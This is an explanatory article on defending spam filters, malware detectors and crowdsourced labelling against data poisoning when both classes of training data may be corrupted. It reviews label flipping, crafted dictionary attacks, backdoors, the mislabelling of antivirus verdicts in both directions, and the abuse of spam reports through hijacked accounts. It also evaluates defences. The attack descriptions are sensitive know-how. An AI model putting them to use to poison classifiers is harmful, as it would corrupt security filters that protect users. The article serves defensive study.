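# Defending classifiers when both classes of training data are poisoned

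## What it means to poison one class or both

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples a machine-learning model learns from so that the trained model makes errors. One common target is the two-class classifier, which learns from a training set of labelled examples to sort inputs into a positive and a negative class. A spam filter is the standard example. Its training set contains emails labelled spam (the positive class) and emails labelled ham, meaning legitimate mail (the negative class). Single-class poisoning puts corrupted examples into only one of these classes, while two-class poisoning puts them into both, possibly in very different amounts. The distinction matters because many defences compare suspect examples with data the defender assumes is clean, and that data is often the other class.

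A filter makes a false positive when it marks a ham email as spam, and a false negative when it lets a spam email into the inbox. False positives are more harmful. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, who showed in 2008 how to poison the open-source filter SpamBayes, note that a typical user reads most of the inbox but rarely opens the spam folder, and so may never see a ham email that was marked as spam.

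SpamBayes also illustrates how mislabelled training emails cause errors. It gives each word a spam score based on how often the word occurs in training emails labelled spam and in those labelled ham, then combines the scores of the most informative words in a new message. Labelling genuine ham as spam raises the scores of ordinary words, which produces false positives. If spam is labelled as ham, words typical of spam get lower scores and the filter produces false negatives. An attacker who can poison both classes can cause both kinds of error at once.

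### Wrong labels and crafted examples

The simplest way to poison a training set is label flipping, in which the attacker gives genuine examples the wrong label. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model. However, label flipping can require many examples, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Choosing which examples to flip at random is also inefficient. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert used optimisation to look for the flips that do the most damage to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. Finding the best set of flips exactly is computationally intractable, so practical attacks approximate it.

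Crafted examples go further, because the attacker designs the content as well. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), showed that an attacker can partly predict how an SVM's decision boundary will move in response to a new training point, and can then adjust that point step by step in the direction that raises the error. In the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), Cinà and colleagues write attacks of this type as one optimisation nested inside another. In simplified notation:

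$$\max_{P}\; L(V, w^*) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* = \arg\min_{w} L(D \cup P, w)$$

Here $D$ is the clean training data, $P$ the poison, $w$ the model's parameters, $L$ the error measure and $V$ a set of clean examples on which the attacker wants the model to fail. The defender solves the inner problem by training the model, and the attacker solves the outer one. Their objectives conflict, and every change to $P$ changes the trained model, so large neural networks require a lot of computation.

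A crafted example need not carry a wrong label at all. In the dictionary attack of Nelson and colleagues, the attacker sends emails stuffed with tens of thousands of ordinary words. The victim files them as spam, quite correctly, and the filter learns that ordinary words indicate spam. With 101 such emails added to a training set of 10,000, the filter was so inaccurate that most users would gain nothing by keeping it on. A person who checked every label by hand would find no mistake. (The figure of 1% does flatter the attack a little. At 204 emails, one version of it contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set.)

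### What the attacker wants

The dictionary attack aims to lower overall accuracy. Other authors call such attacks indiscriminate, error-generic or availability attacks, the last because people switch off a filter that fails often enough.

A targeted attack aims to make the filter misclassify particular inputs while leaving it mostly intact. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing competing bids, and so sends the customer spam that names the rivals' companies, products and staff. They tested this attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, adding 300 attack emails to an initial inbox of 5,000 messages. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target email changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets.

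A backdoor is poisoning that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever an input carries a chosen pattern. In a spam filter, the pattern might be an odd phrase that always gets a message through. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared how backdoors and label flipping show up in ordinary testing. They used two ten-class sets of small images, handwritten digits and items of clothing, and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on the digits by 7 percentage points. Their backdoor, a white square of three by three pixels in the corner of an image, worked on at least 96.7% of the images that carried it in every condition. Accuracy on clean images changed by at most 1.2 points for the digits and fell by at most 3.3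 points for the clothing. Flipped labels barely affected random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, but these models learned the backdoor almost perfectly. Resistance to one kind of poisoning is therefore poor evidence of resistance to another, and backdoors need their own detection methods.

### Poison that was there from the start

Organisations often retrain a spam filter at regular intervals, say every week. If the first training set was clean, the defender can compare each new batch with it. With embedded poisoning, the defender has no data known to be clean to compare against, because the original training set already contains corrupted examples.

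This undermines even the routine check of counting a model's errors on held-back data. NIST observes that attacks on overall accuracy usually show up in standard performance figures. This is true only if the test data are sound. Suppose a quarter of all the labels are wrong and the defender holds back a random sample of the same collection. A perfect filter would then appear to fail on about a quarter of the sample, and a filter that had learned to reproduce the attacker's labels would score better. Tuning suffers in the same way, because many defences have settings that are usually chosen by trying several values on clean data.

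Defenders can respond in two broad ways before the model goes into use. Sanitisation tries to find suspect examples and remove or relabel them before training. It assumes that poisoned examples look different from normal examples with the same label, and it can miss poison or discard good data. Robust training keeps all the examples but changes the learning procedure to limit the influence of any small group of them, for instance by training several models on separate portions of the data and combining their predictions by vote. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* lists four more families of defence, which inspect or repair a finished model, reconstruct a backdoor's pattern, or screen inputs once the model is in use.

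### Counting poison under each label

A defender facing two-class attacks needs to know how much poison there is under each label, which a single total doesn't show. Two measures are useful for each label. Attack strength is the number of poisoned examples under the label, and contamination rate is the share of examples under the label that are poisoned.

The main spam experiments on two-class poisoning come from *BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2024). BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, scores a statistical model on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. The paper describes each attack by a pair of strengths, (h, s), where h is the number of spam emails labelled ham and s is the number of ham emails labelled spam. Each letter refers to the false label, so attack (0, 5000) consists of 5,000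 genuine ham emails labelled spam.

Their emails came from a public collection assembled for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference. They drew 9,000 of each type for training, and text processing left some of these with no usable words, so that 8,651 ham and 8,835 spam emails remained. The attacker's emails came on top of these. For attack (2000, 4000) the contamination rates are therefore

$$\frac{2000}{8651 + 2000} = 18.8\% \text{ of the ham-labelled set,} \qquad \frac{4000}{8835 + 4000} = 31.2\% \text{ of the spam-labelled set.}$$

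The denominator includes the poison because the attacker adds it to the pile. If the attacker could only relabel emails already in the training set, each flip would move an email from one pile to the other, and the same two poison counts would produce higher contamination rates. The ham-labelled pile would lose 4,000 emails and gain 2,000, ending at 6,651 with 30.1% contamination. The spam-labelled pile would end at 10,835 with 36.9%. Published attack strengths are hard to compare without knowing whether the experimenters added emails or relabelled existing ones.

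A hypothetical word that occurs in 10% of genuine ham and 1% of genuine spam is a good sign of ham. After attack (2000, 4000), it occurs in about 8.3% of the emails labelled ham and 3.8% of those labelled spam. Contamination of both classes has narrowed the gap from 9 percentage points to 4.5, making the word less useful to the filter. The gap also halves for a word that is typical of spam.

The total amount of poison can also be misleading. The three attacks below each add 6,000 emails, or 25.5% of the resulting training set, but divide them differently between the classes. The contamination rates follow from the email counts. Li and colleagues measured the accuracies on 3,000 ham and 3,000 spam emails, with no defence in place. The LSTM is a neural network that reads a text word by word.

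| Attack (h, s) | Ham-labelled set poisoned | Spam-labelled set poisoned | SVM accuracy | Logistic regression accuracy | LSTM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0% | 0% | 95.22% | 96.16% | 96.32% |
| (0, 6000) | 0% | 40.4% | 74.95% | 74.88% | 80.28% |
| (2000, 4000) | 18.8% | 31.2% | 71.42% | 75.91% | 77.38% |
| (4000, 2000) | 31.6% | 18.5% | 71.14% | 74.38% | 79.85% |

In all six two-class attacks in the experiment, splitting the poisoned emails between the classes harmed the SVM and the LSTM more than putting the same number in the spam class alone. For logistic regression, the results differed by about one point at most. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't support strong conclusions. But splitting the poison made the attack no less effective in this experiment, and it left the defender without a clean class.

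### How the two-class problem arose

Researchers recognised that attackers might poison both classes well before anyone built a defence against it. Nelson and colleagues assumed that attack emails are always labelled spam, but acknowledged that ham-labelled ones might allow stronger attacks that put spam in the inbox. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) wrote that an attacker may be able to alter the positive class, the negative class or both. They considered only the positive class, arguing that outsiders can usually create only malicious data, and left insiders who tamper with the benign class to later research.

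In 2018 Miller and colleagues studied embedded poisoning of spam filters. Their defence modelled the spam-labelled emails as a mixture of several groups, so that the poisoned emails would form their own group. It handled a poisoned spam set, but they left simultaneous poisoning of spam and ham to future work. Li, Miller and colleagues extended the approach to other classifiers in *A Scalable Mixture Model Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (2020), but still addressed corruption of only one class. *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (2021), the preprint of the journal article whose experiments appear above, addressed the general case, in which one class or both may be poisoned.

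That work set out a formal threat model, meaning a statement of what each side can do and what it knows. The training set is the union of a clean part and an attack part:

$$D_{\text{train}} = D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{attack}}$$

The attacker knows the subject well enough to obtain or generate legitimate examples of each class, and secretly adds them to the training data with wrong labels. The attacker may poison any subset of the classes and can add a different number of examples to each. The attacker aims to lower accuracy on new data as much as possible.

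The defender has only $D_{\text{train}}$. For a spam filter, the defender does not know which of four cases holds (no attack, poison under ham, poison under spam, or poison under both) or how strong any attack is. Under attack (2000, 4000), the defender would see 10,651 emails labelled ham and 12,835 labelled spam, with no indication of how many in either class are poison. The defender must remove as much poison and as little clean data as possible, then train a classifier about as accurate as one trained without the attack. A method that always removes something would fail when there is no attack, so a defence must be able to detect that the data is clean.

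The threat model is demanding for the defender, but it is lenient in two respects. It covers attacks on overall accuracy but not backdoors, and it assumes that the attacker does not know about the defence, whereas Huang and colleagues had argued that designers should expect attackers to know the learning algorithm. The spam experiments are narrower than the threat model. They use only real emails, picked at random and given the wrong label, as poison. All six single-class attacks poison the spam class, although the threat model also allows poisoning ham alone.

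## Working out who can corrupt each class

A defender can't tell which classes are clean from the training set alone, but knowing where the labels came from can rule out some possibilities before any statistical work. If outsiders have no way to get an email into the ham-labelled pile, for example, only the spam-labelled pile needs cleaning, and ham can serve as a trusted reference (data that a defence assumes to be clean). The defender's first job is therefore to record, for each label, where it comes from, who can write to that source, how many examples they could add, and whether one party can add examples to both classes.

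The inventory should cover people who write the examples as well as people who assign the labels. The attacker in Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack only wrote emails, and so would not appear on a list of everyone with access to the labels.

| Label source | Who can write to it | What limits the number of examples | Can one party reach both labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter: user reports | Anyone with an account, including fake or hijacked accounts | Number of accounts, times reports accepted from each | Yes, by reporting mail as "spam" or "not spam" |
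| Spam filter: known spam senders | Anyone who can send mail from a listed address | Emails from that address that enter the training set | No, only the spam label |
| Malware detector: antivirus verdicts | Anyone who can submit files to a scanning service | Files submitted and later collected for training | Yes, if the attacker can change verdicts in both directions |
| Crowdsourced labels | Anyone who can sign up as a worker | Number of identities, times tasks given to each | Yes, a worker can choose either label |

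### Spam reports and sender lists

Spammers have manipulated user reports for years. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that Microsoft had sued a spammer for gaming its Hotmail spam filters. An associate of the spammer argued that the messages weren't spam, since many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. The spammer had allegedly created those users' accounts to do this.

Attackers can do the same on a larger scale with hijacked accounts. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (*Spam or ham?*, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where spammers were using compromised accounts to vote "not spam" on their own mail. Their method detected 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. One vote from each account would label over a million spam emails as ham.

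*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's classifier between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate. People also abuse feedback to get a competitor's legitimate content treated as abusive. Bursztein's example is a flood of one-star app ratings, but a "report spam" button could be abused in the same way. Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute.

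Using a list of known spam senders to label training emails gives an attacker access to the spam label only. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes an early attack in which the attacker sent ham-like emails from a blacklisted address. The filter labelled them as spam and trained on them. Sending from a blacklisted address was enough, so the attacker needed no account or access to the labelling system.

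Some filters are trained on labels produced by other filters. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes a model trained on message headers, with the verdicts of an existing anti-spam engine as labels. The labels for both classes then come from one source, so the defender has to ask who could cause that engine to pass spam or flag legitimate mail.

### Labels from a crowd

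PhishTank is a public site that collects reports of phishing websites, which imitate banks and other organisations to steal passwords. Anyone can submit a web address or vote on whether someone else's submission is phishing. Moore and Clayton analysed its records from February to September 2007 in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*. They describe a "selfish" attacker, who corrupts the harmless class by voting to have their own phishing sites declared harmless, and an "undermining" attacker, who corrupts the phishing class by submitting legitimate sites and voting to have them declared phishing.

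Moore and Clayton also explain why simple limits on users work badly. A cap on votes would block some of the most useful volunteers, who voted many thousands of times, while an attacker could get around it by registering more identities. Requiring a good record doesn't help much either, because about 97% of submissions were phishing and an attacker could build a reputation by voting "phishing" every time. Excluding everyone with more than 5% invalid submissions would remove 44% of submitters, many of them well-intentioned. Moore and Clayton suggest PhishTank might do best to rely only on its trusted moderators while it suspects an attack.

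That suggestion is practical because the 25 moderators already cast 74% of the 881,511 votes. The number of attackers is also a poor measure of how much data is poisoned, because the average moderator made up only 0.03% of the 3,798 users but cast 3% of the votes.

Research on crowdsourcing often describes the attacker's power as a share of workers. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021), for example, includes attacks in which 10% of workers are malicious, although its workers give numerical estimates rather than choose between two classes. Someone defending a classifier has to convert such a share into a number of examples under each label.

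Collusion complicates the conversion. Suppose five workers label each example, the majority decides, and each worker independently makes a mistake 20% of the time. The majority will be wrong on 5.8% of examples. If two of the five conspire to give the wrong answer on a chosen example, the majority will be wrong whenever at least one of the other three makes a mistake, which happens 48.8% of the time. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) warns that collusion can badly damage methods that assume workers err independently. Some researchers drop that assumption. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, try to identify workers who follow non-random or malicious strategies. Kleindessner and Awasthi, in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, allow almost half the workers to be adversaries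 who collude perfectly. Their model still requires a majority of ordinary workers, which is hard to guarantee when identities are easy to create.

### The worm-signature precedent

Researchers were already considering attacks on both classes in 2006, when Newsome, Karp and Song published *Paragraph*. They studied systems that learn to recognise a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself across a network. An initial classifier, often inaccurate, sorts network traffic into a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool. The learner then looks for strings of bytes that are more common in the suspicious pool. Newsome and colleagues listed poisoning each pool as a separate ability and wrote that an attacker might be able to poison "the suspicious pool, the innocuous pool, or both".

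One of their attacks shows why access to both pools is useful to an attacker. The learner scores traffic by how strongly its byte strings suggest a worm. The attacker chooses some harmless strings that occur together in a small share of ordinary traffic and tries to make the learner associate them with the worm. If this works, some ordinary traffic scores higher than the worm, so any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks legitimate traffic.

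The attack succeeds under two conditions. In simplified notation, they are

$$p < N + (1-N)\beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-N)\left(\frac{N+\beta(1-N)}{p}\right)^{-(1-\beta)\alpha} \le q$$

Here $N$ is the share of the suspicious pool made up of the attacker's decoys. Every decoy contains all $\alpha$ harmless strings, and each worm sample contains a fraction $\beta$ of them. In the innocuous pool, each harmless string occurs with frequency $p$, and the worm's own distinguishing features occur with frequency $q$.

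With ten strings, $\beta = 0.3$ and $q = 0.01\%$, an attacker without decoys needs strings that occur in at most about 8% of innocuous traffic. If decoys make up half the suspicious pool, the limit rises to about 19%. The higher limit helps because the attacker normally can't see the innocuous pool and has to guess $p$. An attacker who can also add traffic to the innocuous pool can plant strings that don't otherwise occur, and so largely control $p$ instead of guessing it. Newsome and colleagues based this last point on the same formula and did not run a separate experiment on poisoning both pools.

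They also identified a weakness in a common way of obtaining clean data. The designers of Polygraph, the system under attack, had proposed filling the innocuous pool with old traffic, recorded before an attacker was likely to know which security hole the worm would use. But a patient attacker can plant harmless strings first and build the worm later, so old data is trustworthy only if nobody could have tampered with it when it was recorded.

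Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues (2008) tried to protect both pools in a later system, *LISABETH*. They limited how much suspicious traffic each network address could contribute and recommended a similar policy for the innocuous pool. This forces an attacker to coordinate many addresses, which makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

### One budget or one for each class

The defender next uses the inventory to set a budget, which is the largest amount of poison to plan for. A total budget $B$ covers every attack $(h, s)$ with $h + s \le B$, where $h$ and $s$ are the numbers of poison examples labeled ham and spam. Separate budgets $B_h$ and $B_s$ cover every attack with $h \le B_h$ and $s \le B_s$.

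Separate budgets make sense when different parties supply the two labels. Assuming that attack emails are always labelled spam, as Nelson and colleagues did, amounts to setting $B_h$ to zero. A total budget suits an attacker who can use the same resources on either label. Someone with 6,000 accounts and one report per account can choose any split, but each report used on one label is unavailable for the other. Many systems need both kinds of limit:

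$$h \le B_h, \qquad s \le B_s, \qquad h + s \le B$$

A defender who divides this attacker's total into 3,000 for each class would overlook the attack (0, 6000). If the defender instead allows 6,000 for each class, they are planning for 12,000 poisoned emails, twice as many as the attacker can produce, and may throw away a lot of good data.

A defender who knows the correct contamination rate for the whole training set can still filter badly, because each class may need a different rate. Attack (2000, 4000) poisons 25.5% of the whole training set. Suppose a defender removes the most suspicious 25.5% of each class, using a filter that ranks every poisoned email as more suspicious than every clean one. The filter would remove about 2,720 ham-labelled emails, including 720 clean ones, and about 3,280 spam-labelled emails, leaving 720 poisoned ones behind. Certificates, which are proved limits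 on what an attack of a stated size can do, also depend on a realistic estimate of that size.

Class sizes also matter, because the same number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share of a smaller class. In PhishTank's records, voters judged only 5,295 of 176,654 verified submissions not to be phishing. In a training set built from those records, 500 extra phishing sites labelled "not phishing" would make up 8.6% of that class, while 500 extra legitimate sites labelled "phishing" would make up only 0.3% of the phishing class.

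An attacker's budget also differs from an error rate. Many models of label noise assume that each label has some fixed chance of being wrong. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) contrasts these models with ones in which an adversary chooses the labels, possibly after seeing earlier data. An audit that finds 2% of labels wrong in an ordinary month is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could do.

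### Malware labels flipped in both directions

Developers of malware detectors need labels for huge numbers of files, so they often take them from antivirus programs. A popular source is VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with more than 70 antivirus engines. Anyone can submit files to it, and dataset builders with the right access can download files and verdicts. Later datasets can reuse these labels. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) built on an earlier collection that took some labels from VirusTotal results and others from file names in a public repository. They also tested mislabelling in one direction. When mislabelled malware made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of adversarial malware that evaded the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

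In September 2026, Yang, Wang and colleagues showed in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that one attacker could corrupt both the malicious and benign labels. They altered malware so that antivirus engines called it benign, and benign programs so that engines called them malicious. The altered files still looked much like the originals to machine-learning detectors, so a detector trained on them learned to misclassify the originals, which the attacker had chosen as targets. The attacker didn't need to know anything about the detector, only to be able to submit files and see the engines' verdicts.

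The researchers labeled files using 13 antivirus engines, treating a file as benign only if all 13 agreed it was, and as malicious otherwise. They then trained eight detectors of different designs and tried to make them misclassify 60 targets (30 malware files and 30 benign programs). All the detectors had classified these targets correctly when trained on clean data.

With 100 poisoned files per target, the attack succeeded on 92.08% of targets on average. It got 96.66% of the malware accepted as benign and 87.50% of the benign programs flagged as malicious. Even five files per target produced an average success rate of 56.25%.

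Yang and colleagues describe 100 files as a poisoning level of 0.06% per target. The attacker poisoned the training set for all 60 targets at once, so the total was 6,000 files, or 3.711% of the training data by their count. With equal numbers of malware and benign targets, about 3,000 of these files were under each label. A defender's budget for this experiment would have to cover the full 3.711%, not just the 0.06% used for each target.

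On VirusTotal itself, the attack worked better on benign programs than on malware. Yang and colleagues submitted 30 altered benign programs, and the average number of engines that flagged them rose from 0 to 25.90. Dataset builders commonly treat about ten detections as enough for a malicious label, so these files could enter a training set as malware. For 30 altered malware files, the average fell from 52.40 to 29.43, still far too many for a benign label. Since the attack has so far been shown to work only for the malicious label on the real service, a defender who relies on VirusTotal might reasonably set a larger budget for poison under that label. A budget of zero for the benign label would still be hard to justify.

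### Six defences against the malware attack

Yang and colleagues tested six defences at the highest poisoning level. Five removed the most suspicious 5% of files from each class. The sixth, DPA (deep partition aggregation), combined the votes of models trained on five separate portions of the data. The table gives the percentage of targets on which the attack still succeeded, for labels from all 13 engines and for labels from Microsoft Defender alone.

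| Defence | Basis of the defence | 13 engines | Defender alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.08% | 97.92% |
| Spectral Signature | Examples that stand out along the main direction of variation | 86.67% | 93.13% |
| DPA | Votes by models trained on separate data | 86.38% | 88.88% |
| Sphere/Slab Filtering | Examples in unusual positions relative to the class centres | 86.19% | 90.42% |
| SCAn | Classes that appear to contain two distinct groups | 84.29% | 92.50% |
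| Beatrix | Unusual correlations between features | 83.10% | 88.75% |
| Loss-Based Filtering | Examples with unusual errors during training | 82.14% | 88.54% |

Loss-Based Filtering was the strongest, but it protected only about six more of the 60 targets for an average detector. Its results also varied a lot. It cut the attack's success from 100% to 55% on one detector that turns files into images, while on another image-based detector success rose slightly, from 88.33% to 91.67%. (The averages for the defences differ by up to 1.9 points from the plain mean of the eight detector results printed beside them. Loss-Based Filtering comes out strongest either way.)

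The filters removed enough files to catch all the poison, but they ranked the files badly. The poison made up less than 4% of each class, and the filters removed 5%. Yang and colleagues explain that most of these defences expect poisoned examples to look abnormal, whereas their poisoned files stayed close to normal ones. Several of the defences were also designed to find backdoors, and the attack used no shared pattern. With DPA, 100 poisoned files per target, spread evenly, put about 20 into each of the five portions, so no model had clean data about that target.

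These results don't show that every defence would fail. The six defences tested did not include the joint mixture defence, which models and cleans all classes together. The researchers also did not test the measures they recommend, such as recording where each file came from, limiting groups of very similar files, and checking files on which antivirus engines disagree. Limiting similar files looks especially promising because the attack depended on many near-copies of each target. The experiments also assumed that the attacker's files would get into the training set, and it is unknown how many would survive a real collection process.

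### Why overall accuracy missed the attack

Poisoning barely changed the detectors' performance on ordinary files. Their average F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, was 97.43% with clean training data. In the attack on all 60 targets with labels from 13 engines, it averaged 97.37% across the five poisoning levels. The largest average drop in any setting was 0.15 percentage points.

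The clean test set contained about 48,000 files, and an attack that succeeds on 92% of 60 targets produces only 55 errors. That is roughly 0.1% of the test set, too few to stand out from a detector's ordinary mistakes.

The defender needs to estimate the attacker's budget differently for targeted harm and for a loss of overall accuracy. The attacker in the spam experiments used thousands of poisoned emails to lower overall accuracy, so for that threat the defender needs to know how much poison each class could contain in total. For targeted harm, the number of wrongly labeled examples an attacker can place close to one chosen target matters more. A contamination rate well below 1% in a class may be tolerable for overall accuracy but still cause the classifier to mislabel a particular company's software or a particular piece of malware.

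## Why defences that trust one class fail

Three defences that came before the joint mixture defence each compare suspect emails with data the defender believes to be clean. The first uses a validation set for this comparison, and the other two use one of the classes. All three can work well when that data is clean. Two-class poisoning makes the defender's belief false, and a one-class attack can too if the defender trusts the wrong class.

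### Rejecting emails that lower accuracy

Nelson and colleagues proposed Reject On Negative Impact, a defence that measures how much each new email would harm the filter. The defender draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from the filter's initial pool of emails. They train the filter on the 20 messages, then on those 20 plus the new email, and count how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong. They repeat this with five pairs of samples in total and discard the email if the average harm is significant. Because the training sample is so small, a single email can have a visible effect.

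Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam emails and on seven versions of their dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. The defence caught every attack email and flagged none of the ordinary spam. Each attack email reduced the number of ham emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while an ordinary spam email reduced it by at most 4.4, so any threshold between those two numbers would have separated the two groups.

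The defence did not catch the targeted attack. Poison aimed at one future email has little effect on how other messages are classified, so testing on the validation sample does not reveal it.

The method also depends on the pool the defender draws both samples from. In their review of adversarial learning, Miller and colleagues place this kind of defence in a setting where the training set starts clean and an attacker corrupts it later. If the training set was poisoned from the start, the validation emails have false labels too.

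A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose attack (2000, 4000) has already hit the pool, and a validation sample contains 25 emails with each label. About 4.7 of the ham-labelled emails will really be spam, and about 7.8 of the spam-labelled ones will really be ham. A dictionary email that makes the filter call ham "spam" causes visible errors on the 20.3 ham emails with correct labels, but it appears to *fix* errors on the 7.8 with false ones. If it changes verdicts at the rate of 6.8 in 25, the apparent damage is only 3.4 emails. A threshold chosen on clean data, somewhere between 4.4 and 6.8, would let it through. (This ignores the training samples, where about five of the 20 messages would also have false labels.)

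Nelson and colleagues' second defence has a similar weakness. The defender trains the filter on half of the training set and uses the other half to choose the cut-off scores for "unsure" and "spam". This stopped the dictionary attack from sending ham to the spam folder, but the filter then marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox. The cut-offs also depend on the labels in the second half, which an attacker may have corrupted.

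In all these tests, the attack emails were labelled as spam. A year later, Nelson and colleagues' *Misleading Learners* (2009) also demonstrated an attack that gets spam into the inbox.

### Giving the attack its own component

Miller and colleagues took a different approach to embedded poisoning in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018), which defends naive Bayes filters. These filters treat the words of an email as independent once its class is known. Such a filter normally has one set of word probabilities for all spam, so it averages ham-like attack emails with the real spam. Miller and colleagues blamed the success of these attacks mainly on the inflexibility of using a single set.

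Their remedy was to describe the spam-labelled emails with two sets of word probabilities, or components, so that the attack could have one to itself. In simplified notation, the probability of an email $x$ in the spam-labelled set is

$$P(x) = (1-\alpha)\,P_S(x) + \alpha\,P_A(x), \qquad P_j(x) = \prod_w p_j(w)^{n_w(x)}$$

Here $P_S$ is the component for real spam, $P_A$ is the component for the attack, and $\alpha$ is the share of emails that belong to the attack. $n_w(x)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the email, and $p_j(w)$ is the probability of $w$ under component $j$.

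The defender doesn't know which emails belong to which component, so they estimate both together with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Start the attack component from the word frequencies of the ham emails, since the attacker is expected to imitate ham.
2. For each spam-labelled email, calculate the probability that it came from the attack component:

$$r(x) = \frac{\alpha P_A(x)}{(1-\alpha)P_S(x) + \alpha P_A(x)}$$

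3. Set $\alpha$ to the average of these probabilities. Recalculate the word probabilities of each component, counting each email towards the attack component in proportion to $r(x)$ and towards the spam component in proportion to $1-r(x)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

Step 2 can be decisive even when an email contains few informative words. Suppose a word has probability 0.010 in ham and 0.001 in spam, and 31.2% of the spam-labelled emails are really ham. If the word appears once in a spam-labelled email and there is no other evidence, the probability that the email belongs to the attack is 82%. If it appears twice, the probability is 98%.

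Two components always fit the data at least as well as one, so the defender also needs a way to decide whether to keep the second. Miller and colleagues used BIC, which balances fit against complexity. In the form that Li and colleagues later used, each parameter adds a penalty of half the logarithm of the number of examples. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words and 12,835 spam-labelled emails, the penalty for a full second component would be about 142,000 points of log-likelihood. If 4,000 of those emails are poison, the fit has to improve by an average of about 35 points per poisoned email. A smaller attack leaves the penalty almost unchanged, so the average improvement per poisoned email has to be larger. Even so, Miller and colleagues found that BIC chose two components for weak attacks.

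If the two-component model has the better BIC, the defender drops the attack component and classifies new mail using the spam component and the ham model. In tests on spam from the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) collection, the attack component captured almost all of the attack and left the spam component essentially unchanged. Miller and colleagues designed the method both for filters retrained on new mail and for attacks embedded in the original spam set.

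The defender relies on the ham being clean at step 1 and again at the end, when the filter compares new mail with the ham model. If an attacker has labelled spam as ham, the attack component starts with some of the vocabulary of real spam. EM only finds a solution near its starting point, so the component could end up holding genuine spam, which the defender then throws away. Even if EM separated the spam-labelled emails perfectly, the ham model would still contain the attacker's spam, because nothing in the procedure removes it.

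### Using one class to clean the other

In 2020, Li and colleagues extended this idea in the clean-class mixture defence. They allowed more components, because real classes contain several kinds of example, and used statistical tests to decide which components were poisoned and which examples within them to remove. The defender removes these examples before training, so the method can protect any type of classifier. Li and colleagues reported promising results on the TREC emails and on Amazon reviews labelled positive or negative.

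The 2020 method assumes that the attacker has poisoned only one class and that the defender knows which. The other class serves as the reference. If a spam-labelled email fits the ham model much better than the spam model, the defender has good reason to think someone mislabelled it.

The same word illustrates what happens to this comparison when the labels are wrong. Its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of its probability in ham-labelled mail divided by its probability in spam-labelled mail, measures how strongly one occurrence points to ham. With clean data the ratio is

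$$\ln\frac{0.010}{0.001} = 2.30$$

In attack (2000, 4000), 31.2% of the spam-labelled set is really ham. This alone raises the word's probability in that set to $0.688 \times 0.001 + 0.312 \times 0.010 = 0.00381$ and lowers the log ratio to 0.97. The attack also makes 18.8% of the ham-labelled set spam, which lowers the word's probability there to 0.00831 and the log ratio to 0.78.

Poisoning the ham set adds little damage in this example because the word is typical of ham. A word with the two probabilities reversed is typical of spam and starts at −2.30. Poisoning the spam set alone weakens it only to −1.97, but poisoning the ham set as well brings it to −0.98. Each kind of mislabelling mostly damages the words typical of the emails the attacker moved.

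| Word | Clean data | Only spam set poisoned | Both sets poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of ham (0.010 in ham, 0.001 in spam) | 2.30 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Typical of spam (0.001 in ham, 0.010 in spam) | −2.30 | −1.97 | −0.98 |

These figures describe a model with one set of word probabilities per class. A mixture model should do better on the class the defender is cleaning, since it can put the poison in a separate component and recover the original contrast. But the same flexibility does harm when the poisoned class is the reference.

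Suppose the attacker has poisoned only the spam set, at a rate of 31.2%, and the defender wrongly uses that set as the reference for cleaning ham. For a genuine ham email with ten occurrences of ham-typical words like the one above, the evidence that it belongs in ham is 10 × 2.30 = 23.0 against a clean spam reference and 9.7 against a poisoned reference with a single component. The evidence is weaker still if the reference is a mixture with one component that perfectly isolates the mislabelled ham. That component describes ham as well as the ham model does, but it covers only 31.2% of the reference. The evidence therefore falls to $\ln(1/0.312) = 1.2$, and adding more ham-typical words to the email doesn't increase it. With a margin that small, chance differences between the two fitted models could decide which genuine ham emails the defender removes.

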